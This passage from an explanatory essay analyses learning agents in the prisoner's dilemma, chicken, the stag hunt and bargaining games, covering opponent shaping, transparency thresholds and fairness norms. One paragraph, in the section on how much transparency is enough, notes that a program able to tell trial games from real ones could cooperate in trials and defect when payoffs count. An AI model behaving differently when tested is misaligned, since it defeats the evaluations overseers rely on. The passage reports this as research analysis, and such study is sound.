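where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The number γ, called the coupling, is the weight of the opponent's parameter relative to the agent's own. With γ = 0, each agent's behaviour depends only on itself. With γ above 0, A changes B's behaviour whenever it changes x, so A's own gradient includes B's reaction.

The cooperation threshold comes from that gradient at the midpoint, where x = y = 0 and both agents cooperate half the time. The slope of σ there is 1/4. A small increase in x therefore raises A's cooperation by a quarter of the increase and B's by γ times a quarter. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, A's own cooperation changes its payoff at the rate (R + S − T − P)/2. B's cooperation changes it at the rate (R + T − S − P)/2. Adding the two effects gives A's slope:

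[(R + S − T − P) + γ(R + T − S − P)] / 8.

In a prisoner's dilemma the first bracket is negative, because cooperating costs A something, and the second is positive, because B's cooperation helps A. The slope is zero at

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

Above γ*, naive learners that start near the midpoint move towards cooperation, and below it they move towards defection. With Hutter's payoffs the slope is −2.5 + 7.5γ. The −2.5 is the slope that drove ordinary naive learners to defect, and the threshold is

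γ* = (40 + 10 − 30 − 0) / (30 + 40 − 10 − 0) = 20/60 = 1/3.

This third matches the required responsiveness in Hutter's model because both numbers measure how much the opponent's cooperation must change with one's own for a benefit of 30 to offset a cost of 10.

Todorov and colleagues checked the formula on other payoffs. A prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 has a threshold of 3/7, and a harsher version with T = 6 and P = 2 has a threshold of 5/7. They tried 100 values of γ between 0 and 1.5, with 20 random starts for each. Average cooperation rose past one half close to the predicted values. (They tested the formula in chicken and the stag hunt as well, where the thresholds are lower.)

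However, γ* only gives the direction of the first steps from the midpoint. In the 3/7 game, the coupling needed to keep moving towards cooperation rises from 1/4 when both agents almost always defect to 2/3 when both almost always cooperate. With γ = 0.5, two agents with equal cooperation rates would start moving towards cooperation but stop when each cooperates two-thirds of the time. With Hutter's payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 10 whatever the opponent does, so the threshold stays at 1/3 as long as both agents cooperate equally often, but not when one cooperates much more than the other.

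Learning also does not always end at an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues limited the parameters to the range from −5 to 5 and found that, in the 3/7 game with γ = 0.7, an agent could gain by leaving the cooperative corner, where both parameters are 5. If A lowers its parameter to about −4.7, it cooperates only 23% of the time, while B still cooperates about 85% of the time because B's parameter remains high. A's payoff rises from 3 to almost 4. Gradient learners may never make such a large jump, but a designer who can choose A's parameter could.

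With γ = 1.5 the cooperative corner does pass the test, but this is because A's behaviour now depends more on B's parameter than on A's own. If B stays at 5 and A moves to −5, A still cooperates 92% of the time, while B's cooperation falls to 8%. A therefore cannot defect effectively, whereas Hutter's agents were free to stop responding to each other.

In a further experiment, Todorov and colleagues let the agents learn the coupling too. They replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network in which two learnable numbers, α and β, weight the agent's own parameter and the opponent's. The threshold then applies to the ratio β/α. Agents that started with α = 1 and β = 1.5 reached high total payoffs, but those that started with both at zero did not reliably discover a cooperative coupling, although the network could represent one.

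A likely reason is the one that made naive learners fail in Hutter's model. When the parameters are held fixed, A's β affects only A's own behaviour, so the naive gradient does not reward A for becoming responsive. Starting from zero adds another obstacle because changing x then has no immediate effect on either agent's action. Five runs per condition give little idea of how often learning might succeed, but they show that access to an opponent's parameters is not enough, because the agents also have to learn to use them.

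### How much transparency is enough?

All of these agents see each other perfectly. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) considers imperfect detection as a possible explanation for why people cooperate in anonymous one-shot experiments. It suggests people expect that when they are about to defect, others will notice with some probability. People form this expectation in everyday life and may carry it into a laboratory where nobody can see them.

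Suppose that a player intends to cooperate and believes that the opponent will cooperate with probability q. If the player switches to defection, the opponent notices with probability d and defects in response. With Hutter's payoffs, cooperating earns the player 30q − 10 more than mutual defection does. Switching to defection earns 30q(1 − d) more. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if

q × d > 1/3.

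A player who is certain that the opponent will cooperate needs more than a 1/3 chance of detection to make cooperation worthwhile. If the probability that the opponent cooperates, q, is 1/2, the chance of detection, d, must be above 2/3. If q is below 1/3, even certain detection is not enough, because the player has too little cooperation to lose. The result depends on the player's beliefs, so a mistaken belief in detection supports cooperation as well as a correct one. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could tell that they were lying.

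A program might have only a partial view of its opponent, such as a measure of how similar the two are. In the games of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and four colleagues, 2023), each program receives this measure as a single number and uses it to set the probability of each action, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. This is far less demanding than reading source code.

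*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* replaces the single number with a belief that assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A program adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if the total is at least 80%.

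The experiments used eight programs and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, −1, 3 and 0 for R, S, T and P. This is Hutter's game on a different scale. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes on average, from 0 for no information to 1 for certainty. The beliefs could blur the opponent with programs that behave similarly or with programs whose code looks similar. The lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium was:

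| Caution level | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred by behaviour | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Blurred by code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. At a caution level of 0.8 with beliefs blurred by behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the experiments simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. From the threshold upwards, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below it none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection. (The paper uses cooperation as a model of collusion, so there a high threshold is good news.)

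More cautious programs need more information, and programs that demand certainty cooperate only under full transparency. The change is abrupt partly because all programs in a run share one caution level and switch their action as soon as the total reaches it. The thresholds also depend on the choice of programs and on a convention for two pairs among the eight, whose outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. The table assumes that certain proof searches fail. If they succeed, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but cautious programs can also cooperate in isolated ranges of low transparency, so there is no longer a single threshold.

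The amount of information matters less than whether it reveals a planned defection. The same paper proves that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes, then equilibria in which neither player randomises can produce only the outcomes that such equilibria produce in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A player could know its opponent's maker, model family and most of its code and still miss a planned defection. A series of trial games could also miss it, because a program that can tell the trials from the real game can cooperate in every trial and defect when the payoffs count.

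## What happens in chicken and the stag hunt?

In the prisoner's dilemma, transparent agents that shape each other's learning almost always end up cooperating. Chicken and the stag hunt have several equilibria, so the agents also have to settle on one. In chicken, each agent prefers a different equilibrium, and agents that try to shape each other's learning sometimes do worse than agents that don't. In the stag hunt, both agents prefer the same equilibrium, and shaping each other's learning can help them reach it.

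### Naive learners in chicken move apart

In Hutter's version of chicken, each driver gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. When B swerves with probability q, the slope of A's payoff with respect to A's own probability of swerving is 30 − 40q, so A learns to swerve more if q is below three-quarters and less if it is above.

Suppose A starts by swerving 51% of the time and B 49%, and both adjust their probabilities directly with a step size of 0.01. At first both swerve more, but A's probability rises slightly faster because B swerves less often. The gap grows by 40% with every step. After five steps, A is at 78% and B at 68%. A has now passed three-quarters, so B gains by going straight and starts to swerve less, which gives A even more reason to swerve. After fifteen steps, A always swerves and B never does.

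Hutter's naive learners ended up the same way, even though they had the option of predicting each other's decisions. One learned to always cooperate and the other to always defect, and small differences in their starting parameters determined which did which. They avoided crashing but averaged 20, compared with the 30 they would have averaged if both had swerved.

### Shaping becomes pressure to go straight

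The effect of opponent shaping in a one-shot game depends on whether one agent's cooperation makes cooperating more or less attractive to the other. For agents with one probability each, the shaping term in A's slope is

η × (A's gain as B cooperates more) × (R + P − S − T).

The last factor is the change in B's slope as A goes from never cooperating to always cooperating. A gains from B's cooperation in all three games, so this factor determines the direction. The stag hunt below is the version in which a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does.

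| Game (R, S, T, P) | R + P − S − T | Shaping pushes an agent towards |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (30, 0, 40, 10) | 0 | neither action |
| Chicken (30, 0, 40, −30) | −40 | going straight |
| Stag hunt (4, 0, 3, 3) | +4 | hunting stag |

In chicken, A can make B swerve more by going straight more often. B has the same reason to press A.

Hutter's agents have a richer choice, because they can also make their actions depend on a prediction. He gave them the same training as in the prisoner's dilemma, with these results:

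| Pair of learners | Usual outcome in chicken |
|---|---|
| Two naive learners | one always swerves, the other never does |
| LOLA with η = 3 against LOLA with η = 1 | the agent with η = 3 mostly goes straight and its opponent swerves |
| SOS with η = 3 against SOS with η = 1 | the same |
| Two LOLA agents with equal η | as for naive learners at low η; mutual swerving is the most likely outcome at some intermediate values |
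| Two SOS agents with equal η | no significant difference from naive learners at any η |
| First-order LOLA or SOS pairs with high η | both go straight |

LOLA agents gained little by cooperating with each other. Pairs with η = 1 averaged 22.50 and pairs with η = 3 averaged 21.17, which is within the margin of error of the naive learners' 20. A larger η does not always win, since a LOLA agent with η = 10 earned nothing against one with η = 1.

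### The advantage of a visible commitment

Transparency makes mutual swerving a possible equilibrium. Suppose A acts like εGroundedFairBot and nearly always copies what it predicts B will do. B then earns 30 by always swerving and about −30 by never swerving, because A would go straight too. Looser copying can also work. If A always swerves for an opponent that always swerves, a responsiveness above 1/3 is enough to make constant swerving B's best reply, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma.

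The games differ because punishing a defector raises the punisher's own payoff in the prisoner's dilemma but lowers it in chicken. An agent that answers defection with defection earns 10 instead of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it would want to defect anyway. In chicken, it earns −30 instead of 0. If B stops responding to A and always goes straight, A loses 30 each time it retaliates. A therefore has a strong incentive to learn to swerve, which gives B 40.

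Game theorists have long called this the advantage of commitment. According to *Elements of Game Theory* (2015), the player who convincingly commits to going straight will beat any rational opponent. Refusing to play is no escape, since it amounts to swerving. The usual example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

Hutter's agents can do something similar by setting two of their four probabilities to zero: the chance of acting on a prediction and the chance of cooperating without one. The SOS agent with η = 3 learned to do this against the agent with η = 1. Its policy of going straight whatever the other agent did was visible to that agent, which learned to swerve.

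Transparency therefore helps both a driver who offers to swerve if the other does and a driver who refuses to swerve at all. But refusing only helps if the other driver swerves, and if both commit to refusing, they crash.

### Why the first-order versions crash

Hutter mostly used the exact slopes for LOLA and SOS, but he also tested first-order versions, which use the small-η approximation. When he set η high in these versions, LOLA pairs and SOS pairs learned to go straight, the worst outcome in the game for both agents.

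A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose two agents can't predict decisions, and each has a single parameter that the S-shaped function turns into a probability of swerving. Both start with a probability of one half and η = 10. B's naive slope is 0.25 × (30 − 20) = 2.5, so A forecasts that B will raise its parameter by 25, which would make B practically certain to swerve. A's best reply is to go straight. B makes the same forecast about A.

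The exact and first-order versions agree on the direction, but not on the size of the step:

| | Exact | First-order |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of B's probability of swerving | almost 1 | 6.75 |
| Naive and anticipating terms | −2.5 | −60 |
| Shaping term | almost 0 | −312.5 |
| A's total slope | −2.5 | −372.5 |

The first-order version extends B's current slope in a straight line and predicts a "probability" of 675%. The exact version passes the forecast through the S-shaped function, so the prediction stops at 100%. Its shaping term also disappears, because an opponent that is already certain to swerve can't become more likely to do so.

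With a step size of 1, the first-order agents land at a parameter of about −372. Each expects −30, but the slope of the S-shaped function is practically zero there, so they can't learn to change their behavior. The exact agents land at −2.5, where each still swerves about 8% of the time. They crash in most encounters at first, but the slope is still large enough for them to keep learning. This is probably why only the first-order versions end in permanent mutual defection.

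SOS does not prevent this, although Letcher and colleagues designed it to curb arrogant behaviour. It fades the shaping term only if that term points against the naive and anticipating terms combined, or if the naive slope is close to zero. In the example, the combined slope is −60, the same direction as shaping, and the naive slope is +2.5, so SOS leaves the shaping term at full strength. The naive slope is positive because swerving is the better reply to the opponent's current play, but as Hutter points out, nothing in SOS keeps the update from pointing against the naive slope. Even two agents that are already crashing may not swerve more, because each anticipates that the other is about to swerve.

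Willi and colleagues found the same crash in agents without decision transparency. In their chicken game, both drivers get 0 if they both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. At a high assumed learning rate, first-order LOLA and SOS crashed, while exact LOLA and COLA swerved. Chicken was the only game they tested where exact and first-order LOLA learned different behavior.

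But mutual swerving is easier to reach in that game than in Hutter's. A driver loses so little by yielding, relative to crashing, that even in the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves 99% of the time, versus 75% with Hutter's payoffs. Exact LOLA and COLA succeed in that game but may not in conflicts where yielding means a large loss.

Hutter also trained agents on an infinitely repeated game of chicken with a discount factor of 0.99, using the average payoff per round to keep the scale the same. Over a wide range of η, these agents cooperated more than the transparent agents did in the one-shot game. He lists several differences that might matter. Agents in the repeated game can respond to their own last move as well as the opponent's, both respond to the same history, and they collect a payoff in every round, whereas in mutual prediction only the final action counts. The experiments don't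 separate these factors.

### Imposed coupling removes the conflict

Todorov and colleagues build the response into the policy, so that an agent can't unlearn it. With Hutter's payoffs for chicken, the coupling above which naive learners at the midpoint start moving towards cooperation is

γ* = (40 − 30 − 30 − 0) / (30 + 40 + 30 − 0) = −20/100 = −0.2.

A negative threshold means that the learners start moving towards swerving even without coupling. This is true of the pair that began at 51% and 49%, yet one of them ended up never swerving. The formula describes only the first steps of two agents that are at the same point and move together.

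Even agents that stay together need more coupling as they go on. If both swerve with probability p, the coupling that keeps them moving upwards is

(40p − 30) / (70 − 40p).

This is −0.2 when each agent swerves half the time, 0 when each swerves three-quarters of the time, and 1/3 when both nearly always swerve. With γ = 0.1, the agents would stop when each swerves 84% of the time.

The larger problem is that the agents' parameters move apart. Near the midpoint, a small difference between them grows at a rate proportional to (1 − γ)². One factor of 1 − γ arises because coupling makes the agents' behaviour more alike than their parameters are. The other arises because an agent that becomes more reckless makes its opponent more reckless too, which reduces what the first agent gains. At γ = 0.5 the agents move apart a quarter as fast as uncoupled ones, so both may reach high levels of swerving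 before the gap matters. But the gap stops growing only at γ = 1.

At γ = 1 the two probabilities are

p_A = σ(x + y) and p_B = σ(y + x),

which are equal whatever the parameters are. Neither agent can go straight more often than the other. Each agent's payoff is then −30 + 100p − 40p², which rises all the way from −30 at p = 0 to 30 at p = 1, so naive learners head for mutual swerving from any starting point.

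Coupling this strong settles the conflict by removing the option to commit. Hutter's agents kept that option because each could lower its own responsiveness to zero. To get the benefit of γ = 1, a designer would have to prevent either side from changing the formula, and a side that expects to win the contest has no reason to agree.

Todorov and colleagues tested their threshold in a chicken game with R = 3, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 0, where γ* is 1/7. Average cooperation rose above one half near that value. This is weak evidence that both agents swerve, because the average is also one half when one agent always swerves and the other never does. The total payoff doesn't distinguish the two outcomes either, since it is 6 whether one agent swerves or both do. The chicken runs also started about ten times closer to the midpoint than the runs in the other games, so the gap between the agents was smaller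 from the start.

### In the stag hunt, safety competes with payoff

A stag hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who is also hunting stag, but fear that the partner won't turn up can still prevent cooperation. Suppose that hunting stag together pays 4, hunting stag alone pays 0, and hunting hare pays 3 whatever the partner does. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the slope of a hunter's expected payoff in its own probability of hunting stag is 4q − 3.

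Apart from a factor of ten, this is the slope from chicken with the sign reversed. The turning point is again three-quarters, but the agents now do best by matching each other. If they start at 51% and 49%, the gap between them shrinks, and both drift towards hare because neither hunts stag often enough to make it worthwhile for the other.

*Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) gives the general rule for a population of hunters. If a hare is worth some fraction of a stag, stag hunting spreads when more than that fraction of the population already hunts stag, and dies out when less than that fraction does. Stag is the safer choice only if a hare is worth less than half a stag, and here a hare is worth three-quarters of one.

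The sign of γ* reflects the same comparison. Its numerator, T + P − R − S, is positive exactly when hare is the safer choice, or risk-dominant. The denominator is positive in every stag hunt. With the payoffs above,

γ* = (3 + 3 − 4 − 0) / (4 + 3 − 3 − 0) = 2/4 = 0.5.

Uncoupled learners at the midpoint therefore move away from stag. Todorov and colleagues write that γ* is at most zero in the stag hunt, so that cooperation is attractive from the start. This claim depends on their payoffs of R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, which make γ* exactly 0. Even with these payoffs, uncoupled learners at the midpoint have no slope in either direction.

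The coupling needed also depends heavily on where the agents start. In the 4/0/3/3 game, two agents that both hunt stag with probability p need a coupling above (3 − 4p)/(4p) to move toward stag. This threshold is 2 at p = 1/4 and 0 at p = 3/4. Even γ = 1, which removes the conflict in chicken from any starting point, leads to stag only if both agents start above p = 3/8. Below that, they can stay stuck with hare because a small increase in stag hunting by both lowers their expected payoff.

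### Basins of attraction

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. In chicken, each of the two basins leads to an equilibrium that favors a different player. In the stag hunt, one equilibrium is better for both players, so a designer can reasonably ask how to enlarge its basin.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, describe how hunters end up in the worse equilibrium. A little doubt makes one hunter choose the safe option. The partner sees this, grows more doubtful and does the same. If both start with enough trust, they reach the better equilibrium instead. The payoff for hunting alone strongly affects which equilibrium they reach, even though neither equilibrium involves hunting alone.

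In the 4/0/3/3 game, learners that adjust their probabilities directly in small steps reach stag only if their two starting probabilities of playing stag add up to more than 1.5. If every starting point is equally likely, the chance of this is 1/8. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved an upper limit on such learners' chance of reaching stag, which is 7/16 in this game. The limit excludes the 9/16 chance that both learners start below three-quarters, where they are certain to fail.

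The limit falls as the loss from hunting stag alone grows. Tang and colleagues also trained agents with a standard learning algorithm on stag hunts in which each agent received 4 if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, it lost between 5 and 100, depending on the game, and the other received 3. The agents rarely found the equilibrium in which both hunt stag, and found it less often as the loss grew. At a loss of 100, an agent would have to be about 99% sure that its partner would hunt stag for hunting stag to be the better choice.

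Their remedy is to train agents on many versions of the game with random payoffs, then keep the pair that does best in the original game. In some of these versions, hunting stag is easy to learn. With N versions, the chance of finding the stag equilibrium is at least 1 − 0.6^N, which is more than 99% for ten versions. This works well for someone who trains both agents, but it doesn't give an agent a way to deal with a partner that is already shifting towards hunting hare.

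Peysakhovich and Lerer made only one of the two agents prosocial, so that it values its partner's payoff as well as its own, and proved that this enlarges the stag basin. Suppose A weighs both payoffs equally in the 4/0/3/3 game. Hunting stag alone is now worth 1.5 to A instead of 0, because B still gets a hare. The value to A of catching a hare while B hunts stag falls from 3 to 1.5. A then prefers stag whenever B hunts stag more than 3/8 of the time, and the share of starting points that lead to stag rises from about 13% to 38%, even though B is still selfish.

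According to Peysakhovich and Lerer, both agents in the stag hunt rank the equilibria in the same order, so when one learns towards the better equilibrium, the other has an incentive to follow. The same generosity would backfire in chicken, because an agent that swerves more often gives its opponent a reason to go straight.

### Shaping enlarges the stag basin

An opponent-shaping agent can take the lead in a similar way without caring about its partner. Let two LOLA agents with η = 0.1 both start at one half in the 4/0/3/3 game. Their slopes are made up as follows:

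| Naive | Anticipating | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.6 |

The anticipating term is negative because each agent forecasts that the other will hunt stag less. The shaping term is positive because when an agent hunts stag more, stag becomes more attractive to its partner, and the agent gains if the partner joins in. Agents that both start with a 50% probability of hunting stag still end up hunting hare. But agents with equal starting probabilities now need only 58% instead of 75% to reach stag, and the share of starting points that lead to stag rises from about 13% to 35%. The anticipating term alone would not have moved the boundary between starting points that lead to stag and those that lead to hare.

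Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, measured this effect with Meta-MAPG, a method that accounts for several future updates. It corrects the naive slope for how an agent's current policy affects its own later learning and its partner's. On a grid of 441 starting points in a stag hunt, naive learners reached the stag equilibrium from 27.0% of them and Meta-MAPG agents from 42.6%. The additional points lay along the boundary between the naive learners' basins, and every point that led naive learners to stag also led Meta-MAPG agents there.

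The part that concerns the partner accounted for the whole gain. In 100 runs per method, agents with only the own-learning part reached stag 27% of the time, the same as naive learners, while agents with only the partner part matched the full method at 42%. Naive learners with steps scaled up to the same average size stayed at 27.2%, so larger steps did not cause the gain. A stronger correction extended the basin to 62.8% in a separate test.

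Constant shaping also changes where learning settles, as it did in the tandem game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose fading the shaping out once the agents are in the right basin of attraction, so that ordinary learning can take them to a true equilibrium. Fading made no measurable difference in their stag hunt, where 42.5% of runs succeeded with it and 41.25% without it.

Too much shaping can still prevent cooperation in the small LOLA example, even though the agents share a goal. With η = 0.25, suppose that A starts out hunting stag 90% of the time and B 10%. A's update is based on B switching to stag, and B's is based on A switching to hare, but neither switches. A ends up always hunting stag alone for a payoff of 0, while B collects its hare every time.

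Agents with neural network policies have not yet shown a clear benefit. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran each method 25 times on a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two agents have to coordinate. With every method, more than half of the runs ended with a return of zero. Agents using only the partner part had the highest average return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners, but 4.68 of that came from a single run that reached 117. Ordinary learners more often found a way to cooperate.

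## What happens when agents disagree about what is fair?

Chicken is the simplest conflict over equilibria. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but both face the same choices and payoffs, so two drivers who wanted to be fair could toss a coin to decide who swerves. Many conflicts are asymmetric, and in those even agents that want to be fair may disagree about what fairness requires.

### Why symmetric games hide the problem

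Suppose two friends, A and B, want to go to a concert together. A prefers Bach and B prefers Stravinsky. If they go together, each gets 3 at their favourite concert and 2 at the other one. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. Going together to either concert is a Pareto-efficient equilibrium. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls a game a bargaining problem if it has several such equilibria and the players rank them differently.

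The friends can solve this by letting a coin toss they both see choose the concert. Each gets 2.5 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the coin, because they would then sit alone. Without a shared signal, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each choosing their own favourite concert 60% of the time. They then end up at different concerts 52% of the time and average 1.2 each, less than either would get by always giving way.

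A welfare function is a rule that scores joint outcomes. It is impartial if swapping the two players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged. Stastny and colleagues argue that in a symmetric game like this one, all impartial welfare functions select the fair coin.

Now let Bach be worth 4 to A and 1 to B, and Stravinsky 2 to each. If a shared random device sends both friends to Bach with probability t, A gets 2 + 2t on average and B gets 2 − t. Three common welfare functions now lead to three different choices:

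| Welfare function | What it maximises | Best t | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the total, 4 + t | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | the smaller payoff, 2 − t | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nash | the product, (2 + 2t)(2 − t) | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |

(The egalitarian and Nash functions count gains over the disagreement point, which is what the players get if they fail to agree. Here it is 0 for both.)

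Impartiality still excludes some outcomes. For example, no impartial welfare function would favour payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10). But each of the three choices in the table can be justified by a respectable principle.

Part of the dispute is about units. If we double B's numbers, Bach is worth (4, 2) and Stravinsky (2, 4), and the game becomes symmetric. The totals are now equal, so the utilitarian function is indifferent between the two, and the egalitarian choice moves from Stravinsky to the coin toss. The Nash choice does not change, because doubling one factor doubles every product. The utilitarian and egalitarian functions therefore need some way of comparing one person's payoffs with another's.

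The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also avoids such comparisons. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that it keeps the players' gains in proportion to the most that each could have gained. In the concert game it gives 3 and 1.5, like the Nash function. But suppose the options are (5, 10), (10, 0) and any lottery between them. The Nash function selects (5, 10), while Kalai-Smorodinsky selects a lottery worth 6.67 to each, because each could have got at most 10. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes that the Nash solution tends to react more strongly to one player's bargaining advantage, and cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky.

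People find these games hard too. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008) reports that players often coordinated on a conspicuously labelled option when both earned the same from it, but the labels lost much of their effect when the two players' payoffs differed even slightly. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes improved coordination in symmetric games but not in asymmetric ones.

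Symmetry doesn't always help agents agree. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports that language models bargaining as driving agents failed to agree in 330 of 1,080 trials. They agreed less often when traffic densities were equal than when they differed, possibly because a longer queue on one side gives both agents a reason to let that side go first.

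### A responder that learns to refuse

Opponent shaping can help an agent hold out for a fair share. Hutter shows this in a two-option ultimatum game, where a proposer divides $10 by offering either an equal split or $8 for itself and $2 for the responder. The responder always accepts the equal split but can refuse the other offer, which leaves both with nothing. Let p be the probability of an equal offer and r the probability that the responder accepts an unequal one. The payoffs are

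V_proposer = 5p + 8(1 − p)r and V_responder = 5p + 2(1 − p)r.

The slope of the proposer's expected payoff in p is 5 − 8r, so the proposer learns to offer equal splits more often only while r is below 5/8. The responder's slope in r is 2(1 − p), which is positive as long as unequal offers sometimes occur, because $2 is better than nothing. A naive responder therefore always moves towards accepting unequal offers, and once r passes 5/8, the proposer moves towards making them.

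A LOLA responder also takes into account how its refusals affect the proposer's next step. With both probabilities at one half and η = 1, the slope in the responder's parameter is made up as follows:

| Naive | Anticipating | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | −0.03 | −0.49 | −0.27 |

The total is negative, so the responder learns to refuse more often. When r is one half, this happens if the proposer makes equal offers between roughly 27% and 93% of the time. Outside that range, the proposer's probability would change too little to make up for the lost $2.

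An SOS responder never learns to resist a bad offer. To prevent arrogance, SOS keeps its update from pointing against the LookAhead update, which always favours accepting. Because the responder has only one parameter, its update can therefore never favour rejecting. The language models in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) likewise accepted most offers, while Bayesian agents, which aggressively maximised their gains, often refused.

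Hutter mapped the direction of learning but not its endpoint, and a LOLA proposer also has leverage, because the responder gains more by learning to accept unequal offers when the proposer makes them more often. Still, the responder has a clear justification for refusing in this game. Both splits total $10, and the equal one has the higher minimum and the higher product, so none of the three welfare functions favours the $8 offer. In the asymmetric concert game, A can defend Bach for its higher total and B can defend Stravinsky as the more equal result, but they both get nothing if both hold out.

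### When agents with different norms meet

Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when two principals, the people or organisations that deploy learning agents, train their agents separately. They speak of normative disagreement when the agents' training followed inconsistent welfare functions. Their experiments used four repeated games:

| Game | Temptation to defect | Competing fair outcomes |
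|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | yes | no |
| Coin Game | yes | no |
| Iterated asymmetric concert game | no | yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | yes | yes |

In the last game, which is new, two coins appear on a grid at a time. The players can collect the "Cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one of them benefits more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the "Disagreement coin". The players' total payoff is highest if both always go for the Cooperation coin. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, it is better for the player who benefits less to sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

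One of the two learning methods was LOLA, which has no explicit welfare function. The other, amTFT, is a form of tit-for-tat for larger games. It learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a punishment policy that minimises the opponent's reward. The agent cooperates until it detects a defection, then punishes for a while. Stastny and colleagues trained some amTFT agents on the utilitarian function and others on an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

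In tests, the agents played both with the partner they had trained with (self-play) and with a partner from a separate training run (cross-play). A score of 0 meant failed cooperation, and 1 meant the best possible outcome under at least one of the welfare functions in use, so agents were not penalized for favoring one of these welfare functions over another.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. The concert game isolates the effect of this difference, because neither agent can gain by going to a different concert from the other. If A is utilitarian and B is inequity-averse, A goes to Bach and B to Stravinsky in every round. If they swap welfare functions, each goes to the concert that the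 other prefers, so they still end up at different concerts.

LOLA agents from different training runs also often failed to coordinate in the concert game, because the runs had settled on different efficient outcomes. In the bargaining Coin Game, however, nearly all LOLA pairs learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, and the few that Stastny and colleagues labelled utilitarian behaved only slightly differently. The LOLA results from the Coin Game therefore provide little evidence about normative disagreement.

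The researchers also chose the settings that worked best in self-play and discarded concert-game runs in which utilitarian training produced the egalitarian outcome. The experiments therefore show what happens when agents have learned their norms well, not how often training achieves this.

### Flexible agents and their exposure

An ordinary amTFT agent responds poorly to an opponent with a different fairness norm. In the concert game, it doesn't treat the mismatch as defection, so it doesn't change its behavior. In the bargaining Coin Game, it mistakes some of its opponent's fair-minded actions for defection and punishes them.

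Stastny and colleagues therefore gave some agents a set of acceptable welfare functions. Such an agent starts with one of them. If the opponent seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its set, and it punishes only if the opponent's behaviour fits none of the norms it recognises. In the concert game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had nothing in common. The amTFT scores in the bargaining Coin Game were:

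| Agent in one role | Other agent: utilitarian | Other agent: inequity-averse | Other agent: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different norms cut the score to 0.12 in one arrangement of roles but did no harm in the other, where the score was 0.92. This is likely because the norms conflict only when the player who gains less claims extra coins and the other treats this as defection. With the norms reversed, one player would allow a claim that the other never makes. In the low-scoring arrangement, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

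But a flexible agent gives way to a rigid one. An agent that accepts either norm ends up following the inequity-averse norm if its opponent accepts nothing else. The concert game shows what this means for the principals. Leaving aside the rounds lost while agents search for a common norm, and assuming that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, their average payoffs per round are:

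| | B's agent is flexible | B's agent insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A's agent insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Choosing an agent is itself a game of chicken, because each principal does better with a rigid agent if the other principal's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is rigid.

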